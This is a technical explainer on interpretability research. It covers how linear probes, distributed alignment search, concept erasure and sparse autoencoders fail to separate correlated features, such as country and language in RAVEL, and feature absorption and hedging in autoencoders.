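If France and Paris always have the same value x, their contribution to the activation is x times the sum of their directions. Any other pair of directions with the same sum would produce the same activations. A probe that reads only France, one that reads only Paris and one that reads half of each would also give identical outputs. No amount of such data can distinguish these cases, whatever the method. If 10 texts in 10,000 mention France without Paris, only those 10 provide evidence for separating the two.

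Cities have a less obvious version of this problem. A city's country determines its continent, so the value of "Europe" is always the sum of the values of "France", "Germany" and the other European countries. Adding a vector to the direction for every European country and subtracting it from the direction for Europe would leave all the activations unchanged. We therefore can't tell from observing activations whether a model has a separate direction for Europe or includes a European part in each country's direction. This is true even though many European cities are outside France.

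An intervention can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a Paris that is in Japan but still in Europe.

### Swapping part of a city's activation

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL dataset (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to test such combinations. It covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations as well as 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For the tests on Llama2-7B, they kept 800 cities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled well. It answered 97% of these prompts correctly.

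The test uses an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the activation for one input with the same part from another input:

1. The model processes a prompt about one city, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and a sentence about another, such as "Tokyo is a large city".
2. The researchers take the residual stream at the last token of each city's name.
3. They replace part of the Paris activation with the corresponding part of the Tokyo activation, and let the model finish the Paris prompt.

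If the part is a linear subspace and P is the projection onto it, the new activation is

h′ = h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

If the model now answers "Asia", the subspace affects the continent. If it affects *only* the continent, the model must still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap.

The *cause* score is the share of swaps that give the targeted attribute the other city's value. The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the model keeps the original city's value, averaged over those attributes. Huang and colleagues average the two scores. Leaving the activation unchanged would give an average of about 50, because isolation would be almost perfect and the cause score almost zero, so the separate scores are more informative.

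### Changing the country alone

The table shows the results for changing the country of cities that played no part in training.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Components that help a classifier predict the country | 59% | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features that help a classifier predict the country | 70% | 40% |
| Adversarial linear probe | The subspace that linear classifiers need to predict the country | 56% | 38% |
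| Binary mask | Individual neurons that change the model's answer | 71% | 45% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A subspace that changes the model's answer | 84% | 30% |
| Binary mask, several attributes | As above, with a penalty for changing other answers | 73% | 59% |
| DAS, several attributes | As above, with a penalty for changing other answers | 66% | 83% |

DAS starts with a random subspace and adjusts it by gradient descent until swapping it between two cities makes the model give the other city's country. Its training doesn't penalize changes to the language or continent, and DAS had the lowest isolation score. Training a method on causal effects therefore isn't enough to separate correlated attributes.

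Penalising side effects helped much more. The multi-attribute version of DAS trains on prompts about all six attributes and is penalised whenever a swap changes an answer that should stay the same. Averaged over the six attributes, this raised the isolation score from 51% to 90% but reduced the cause score from 73% to 57%.

Sometimes the improvement came mostly from the intervention changing less. On prompt templates left out of training, the language subspace had an isolation score of 90%, but intervening on it changed the language only 20% of the time. The country subspace did better, with about 71% on both measures.

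The accuracy of the plain probes is hard to compare with these scores because it was measured at layer 7 and the swaps were made at layer 16. On new prompts about cities in the training data, the probes were almost perfect for all six attributes, but for new cities their accuracy fell to 60% for language and 13% for longitude. Much of their success on the training cities could come from identifying the city and returning a memorised label, just as a map from countries to capitals can itself store the capitals.

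### Why country and language change together

The two hardest pairs of attributes to separate were country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble with the same pairs even though their training objectives differed, so the difficulty probably comes from the model or the data rather than from any one method.

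Correlation can't explain both difficult pairs, because Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude as an example of weakly associated attributes, compared with country and continent or country and time zone. The model may use some of the same directions for latitude and longitude because both require a number as the answer.

Country and language may be hard to separate because later layers compute the language from the country. If so, swapping the country would change the language even if the two had orthogonal directions at the layer where the swap is made. Huang and colleagues describe such changes as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

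These results show that country doesn't share a single direction with all the other attributes, since some swaps change it without changing most of the others. They don't establish whether country and language have nearby directions, share a component or affect each other in later layers.

How well the attributes can be separated also depends on the layer. With multi-attribute DAS, isolation for country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, while the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might have concluded that the model can't separate country from the other attributes.

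### Later methods on the same task

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, includes the country, continent and language of cities. Its single score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the expected answer after an attribute is swapped. Half the prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so the answer should change, and half ask about another attribute, so the answer should stay the same.

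The table shows the score at the best layer for two newer models. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added the random subspaces, which show what a method can score without learning anything about cities.

| Method | Country, Gemma-2 2B | Country, Llama-3.1 8B | Language, Gemma-2 2B | Language, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 51 | 51 | 55 | 57 |
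| Local regions | 60 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | 60 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| DAS | 67 | 64 | 70 | 70 |

Mueller and colleagues see these results as evidence that the attributes can be separated, though they consider the evidence weaker for Llama. For country, this looks optimistic given the random baseline. Swapping a random subspace probably changes few answers, which is enough to be right in the half of cases where the answer should stay the same. If DAS also left all of those answers unchanged, its score of 67 would mean that it changed the country in only about a third of the cases where it should. If it changed the country more often, it must also have changed some answers that should have stayed the same.

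*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduced the local-region method, which divides activation space without labels into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. A mask trained on the task then selects which parts to swap. On continents, the method scored 86 for Gemma and 82 for Llama, about the same as DAS. Using only the centres reduced the country score in Gemma by one point, to 59. This suggests that a city's country depends largely on which region of activation space the city is in. If French cities form one region, moving a city out of it could easily change both its country and its language.

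Muratore and Mathis wanted to avoid needing correct answers. Their method takes a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and reads the expected answers from the model's own probabilities. It performed worse than DAS on all three attributes in both models. They link this to how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers. For continents, the answer with the highest probability was correct on only 44% of prompts.

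### Erasing a concept can erase its companions

Some methods try to remove a concept from a model's activations, for example so that a classifier can't use a person's gender. This can also damage concepts correlated with the one removed.

Return to the texts in which nine out of ten mentions of France come with Paris, and Paris never appears without France. The difference in average activation points along (1, 0.9). Removing the part of every activation that lies along this direction has the following effect:

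| Text | France and Paris readings before | Readings after |
|---|---|---|
| France and Paris | 1 and 1 | −0.05 and 0.06 |
| France only | 1 and 0 | 0.45 and −0.50 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both readings now average zero over the texts about France, as they do over other texts. But the method has also removed almost all of the Paris reading where Paris was present, and in texts that mention only France, it has changed the Paris reading from zero to negative. Mentions of France would now affect the output of a Paris classifier that they didn't affect before.

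*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes the same failure with gender and profession. When the two are correlated, a probe for gender also uses profession features. Removing what the probe uses can reverse the profession feature for some people and make a fair classifier unfair. The paper proves that a probe can mix the two even if the gender features alone are enough for perfect classification and the representation keeps gender and profession separate. The profession features only need to help with a few unusual examples for this to happen.

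Some of this damage is unavoidable. If a method left the Paris reading intact, a new probe could use it to predict France. To make France unpredictable in these texts, the method must therefore also remove any information about Paris that predicts France.

The adversarial linear probe in the city experiments comes from this line of work. It searches for a subspace that, when removed, prevents linear classifiers from predicting the country. The probe's isolation score of 38% in Llama2-7B shows that this subspace also contains much of the information the model uses to answer questions about other attributes.

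### Truth and what a model believes

Probes for truth face a similar problem, because the true answer and the answer a model prefers are usually the same. Gemma-2 2B, for example, correctly answered 80% of the multiple-choice science questions that Muratore and Mathis used for training. A method trained on the correct answers could learn to detect either the true answer or the one the model prefers.

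Muratore and Mathis used different training targets to train subspaces that, when swapped, transfer the answer from one question to another. They then tested pairs of questions in which the model answered the first one incorrectly. If a subspace encodes the model's own answer, swapping it should transfer the wrong answer.

| Training target | Wrong answer transferred |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 72% |
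| Model's preferred answer | 79% |
| Model's probabilities for all four answers | 86% |

The subspace trained on correct answers predicted the model's answers least reliably. The difference between the first two rows is uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs. Much of the improvement in the last row comes from keeping the model's level of confidence, which a single label discards.

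The same reasoning applies to deception. If every lie in a training set comes from a role-play prompt and every honest answer comes from an ordinary one, a probe trained on that set could be detecting either lying or role-play. High accuracy on more examples of the same kind would not show which.

Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a probe that detected information the model didn't use. The probe could identify the moral framing of a text, but the direction for this framing was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the model's moral judgments, and had no measurable effect on them.

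### Training data that separates the features

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on texts in which the features vary independently. For France and Paris, this would require many texts about Lyon or Marseille that don't mention Paris. If the correlation in the equations above is zero and the noise variance is 1, the weights become 0.5 for France and 0 for Paris. For a country and its continent, suitable texts don't exist, because a city's location determines both.

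*Counterfactual data* avoids this problem by specifying what the model should answer after an intervention. RAVEL's results support this approach, though the methods differ in more than their data. Averaged over five types of entity, the three methods trained on ordinary labels or no labels scored between 40 and 49 on new entities. Methods trained on counterfactual answers scored 52 to 57, and multi-attribute DAS scored 60. The last result again suggests that the training data should include answers that should stay the same after an intervention.

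Careful pairing of the examples seems to matter less than their variety. In a multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis kept the examples from a counterfactual dataset but shuffled which ones were paired. Shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while drawing the replacement activations from a smaller set of examples lowered it by 5.6 points. However, the task didn't involve correlated attributes, for which pairs that separate the attributes may matter more.

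### How far to trust a swap

Interchange interventions test whether a model uses a subspace, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned subspace can exaggerate the effect. Swapping part of an activation often changes the model's output more than swapping the whole activation.

Swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Suppose the second city's activation equals the first city's plus (1, 1), and the log odds of the second city's answer are 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. Swapping the whole activation raises the log odds by 1. Swapping only the first number raises them by 3, because the second number doesn't change and so doesn't lower them by 2. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first number isolates the concept better.

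Standard training for distributed alignment search (DAS) favours directions that have a larger effect when swapped than the whole activation does, because its loss keeps falling as the new answer becomes more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in Llama-3.2-3B using the languages of cities from RAVEL. Just before the output, swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on all 100 test pairs. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of a complete swap, most of the excess disappeared, and the same was true across fourteen models.

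Part of the high cause score for DAS may therefore come from its training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting any learned effect alongside the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. They apply the same caution to methods that outscore DAS, such as those in a 2025 competition based on MIB, because a higher score could mean better localisation or a larger excess.

This comparison measures only the size of an effect. Swapping a subspace could change the country as much as a complete swap does but change the language too, so the test also needs prompts about the attributes that should stay the same.

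## Sparse autoencoders trained on features that occur together

Linear probes can mix features that occur together because the labels they learn from are correlated too. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels, but co-occurrence still distorts the dictionary it learns. A dictionary that is too small blends correlated features, and in a larger one, the unit for a general concept can fail to activate when a more specific concept is present. Autoencoders have nevertheless helped researchers change either the country the language model Gemma 2 2B answers about or the kind of fact it gives, without changing the other.

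### What the training rewards

The units of a sparse autoencoder are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than the activation has dimensions. If h is the language model's activation, latent i takes the value zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ), where the vector eᵢ and the constant cᵢ are learned. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from learned directions dᵢ and a constant vector b:

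h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

|h − h′|² + λ(z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + …)

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few latents. The penalty includes the lengths of the latents' directions because training could otherwise shrink it by making the latents' values small and the directions long. The largest autoencoder in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

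Suppose a model represents France as (1, 0) and Paris as (0, 1), and a text about the Louvre activates both with value 1. With one latent for each feature, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation, (1, 1), with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If the two features always occur together with equal values, the single latent reconstructs them just as accurately, so the penalty favours merging them even though the model represents them in perpendicular directions.

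The same arithmetic applies to features that combine freely. If every input has one colour, red or green, and one shape, circle or square, then separate latents for colours and shapes give a sparsity penalty of 2 per input, while latents for "red circle", "green square" and the other combinations give 1.41. In toy experiments on data like this, autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. When three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape, more autoencoders learned the separate features, but not reliably.

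Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the true features are. If every input is one of four combinations at a fixed strength, the activations provide no evidence that the features are colours and shapes rather than combinations.

### A general latent that goes silent

France often appears without Paris, so a single merged latent would reconstruct many texts badly. With two latents, an autoencoder can do better by using one for France without Paris and the other for both together:

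| Text | "France" latent | "Paris" latent | What the active latent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| France only | 1 | 0 | France |
| France and Paris | 0 | 1 | France and Paris |

Both texts are reconstructed perfectly, and each needs only one latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general feature. They proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature appears only alongside another. If both are present with probability q and the general one is alone with probability r, the average penalty falls from 2q + r to q + r. Their proof ignores the length of the directions. With the loss above, which includes it, the penalty would fall to 1.41q + r, so absorption would still lower the loss.

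They confirmed this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. Even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

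The clearest example in a language model comes from spelling. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

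Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. A latent that seems to detect France could therefore miss texts about the Louvre, and a researcher who inspected only the texts that activate it most would not notice the gap. The same problem would affect a latent meant to detect deception.

Absorption is a harmful form of *feature splitting*, which Anthropic researchers described in 2023. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent. For example, "starts with L" may split into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. This split can be harmless, because the two latents together still cover the concept and are easy to find.

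### A small dictionary that blends features

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrower ones cause a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when an autoencoder has too few latents to give each feature its own, a latent takes on parts of correlated features because this reduces the reconstruction error.

Suppose 30% of texts mention France alone, 10% mention both France and Paris, and the rest mention neither. If the two features have orthogonal directions and a single latent points exactly at France, the average squared error is 0.10. Adding a Paris component 0.3 times as large as the France component reduces the error to 0.07. If instead 10% of texts mention France alone and 30% mention both, the best Paris component is 0.85 times as large as the France component. The latent is then close to the sum of the two features.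 The small networks of Elhage and colleagues also kept the sum when they merged a correlated pair.

The experiments with one latent and two orthogonal features gave the following results:

| How the second feature occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first feature only |
| Only with the first | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| More often with the first than without it | A mixture, unless the sparsity penalty was high enough |
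| Less often with the first than without it | The first, minus some of the second |

When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it recovered features that were merely correlated. So in such a simple setting, co-occurrence alone doesn't prevent an autoencoder from separating features.

Chanin and colleagues expected hedging to be common in autoencoders trained on language models, which probably have more features than any dictionary has latents. To measure it, they added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They compared the change with random directions and with the same autoencoder trained for longer without new latents. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

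In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in links to style sheets.

### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents can blend features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five orthogonal features, of which two were active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first, even though training started from the correct solution.

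In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only five latents. Its blended dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Selecting for the lowest reconstruction error would therefore favor the blended dictionary over the correct one.

These results make it harder to infer a language model's geometry from an autoencoder. The true directions were at right angles, and the similarity between latents came entirely from the autoencoder's response to correlation. Li and colleagues found that features active in the same stretches of text had similar directions in Gemma-2-2b, but they measured the directions of latents, so some of that similarity may have come from the autoencoder.

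Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active latents that makes the dictionary directions least similar to each other on average. In their toy models, this gave the true number, and in Gemma-2-2b it matched the best results on a probing task. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents. In the toy model, starting with too many and gradually reducing the number worked, but starting with too few left lasting errors.

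### Larger tests with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features form hierarchies, in which one feature can be active only if another is, as "dog" would require "animal". Features also have weaker correlations with each other. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it, using F1, which reaches 1 only if a detector has no false alarms and no misses. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels.

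Probes detected the features better, but their training and test data had the same correlations, so the probes may have relied partly on companion features. Making the correlations stronger reduced the autoencoders' scores only slightly. The researchers suspect that the hierarchies, which are an extreme form of correlation, and the overlap between directions mattered more.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features appeared only alongside a partner. Theory shows that the best solution for two such features merges them, but no autoencoder merged a pair, and none recovered all the features.

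The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of features that were active. Training on small random batches, the usual method, gave no mergers or full recoveries in another 3,300 runs. The autoencoders also failed when all the features were independent, so co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. About eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, which is a harder problem than in most toy experiments. The √2 calculation shows which solution the objective rewards, but training doesn't always find that solution.

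### Proposed fixes

Matryoshka autoencoders, a design from 2025, train nested dictionaries together. For example, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. A general latent in the smallest dictionary can't stop firing without increasing that dictionary's error, so absorption falls. But the smallest dictionary has very few latents, which makes hedging worse.

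Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out, since hedging makes a general latent respond more when a specific feature is present and absorption makes it respond less. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. In Gemma-2-2b, giving smaller dictionaries somewhat less weight improved several scores, though no single weighting can be right for every pair of features.

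Some newer proposals change how sparse autoencoders are trained. *C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to a sparsity penalty that treats each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages consistent use of latents across inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) uses masking to disrupt co-occurrence patterns in text, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Adding a penalty on the squares of the latents' values seems less promising. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this made training more stable but left more than 200 latents active and the features poorly separated.

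It is hard to tell how much these methods help, because some common measures are unreliable. One measure takes a classifier deliberately trained to be biased, for example on data in which every doctor is a man, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the bias. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on this test could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer, as could scores on a related test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. The disentanglement score based on RAVEL was much more repeatable, varying by only about 0.2% when the same autoencoder was tested again.

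### Groups of latents for countries and relations

If a dictionary spreads a concept over several latents, changing a group of them may work better than changing one. Deng, Hu and colleagues looked for such groups in Gemma 2 2B (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used existing autoencoders with 16,384 latents at each layer and asked the model about the capital, currency and language of ten countries.

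The method for finding a group, which they call a component, has four steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by a few solved examples, and keep the five most active latents at each token in every layer.
2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their values rise and fall together across the tokens of the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, since these tend to be too general.
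4. Treat each connected group of the remaining latents as a component, and set its latents to zero to see how much the model's predictions change.

Usually, only a few components had a large effect. The researchers hand-picked the ones whose removal changed the answer in a way that fitted a country or a relation. They then kept the latents that a country's components shared across the three relations, and those that a relation's components shared across countries.

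Removing the country component made the model predict the capitals of other countries. On the prompt for China's capital, "Beijing" had a probability of 97% before the removal but dropped out of the top five predictions afterward, replaced by "Madrid", "Warsaw", "Rome", "Paris" and "Berlin". Removing the capital component instead made the model predict words connected with China, including "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

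Deng and colleagues steered the model towards a different answer by removing the component for the country or relation in the prompt and amplifying another. They used new questions without solved examples. When the model had to name China's language, replacing the China component with Nigeria's made "English" the top answer, at 71%. Replacing the language component with the capital component gave "Beijing", at 96%.

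Replacing both the country and the relation also worked. On a question about China's currency, amplifying the Nigeria and capital components gave "Abuja" a probability of 70%, while amplifying the Nigeria and language components gave "English" 96%. The table shows how often steering succeeded, grouped by the relation the new answer should reflect. The last column shows the average when the researchers used only the most influential latent for each country or relation.

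| What they replaced | Capital | Currency | Language | Average | Average with single latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% | 75% |

This is good evidence that information about the country and information about the relation can be changed separately. Each replacement changed one part of the question and preserved the other, and the two kinds of replacement could be combined. Removing components for one country and relation also left the model's accuracy on other combinations at or near 100%.

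The high success rates apply to a small set of facts and to components that the researchers selected partly because they had the expected effects. The method worked less well on other tasks. On verb tasks, such as finding a synonym or the past tense, replacing both the verb and the relation succeeded only 19% of the time.

The capital component represents the kind of answer required rather than any particular city, so the results don't show that France and Paris have distinct directions. The component probably raises the scores of capitals in general, much as the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b raise many possible answers. The country component could supply everything connected with one nation. On the prompt for Nigeria's capital, removing the capital component reduced "Abuja" from 85% to 3.4% but raised "Lagos", the country's largest city, from 11% to 17%.

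Replacing China with Nigeria also changed the answers about capital, currency and language. This could happen if the country's component carried all three or if later layers looked them up from the country. The experiment did not include changing a country's capital while keeping its language, although RAVEL tests this kind of separation between a city's attributes. It also did not measure the angle between a country's direction and its capital's. A direct test for France and Paris would need a component for each, and would have to change the city without changing answers about the country.
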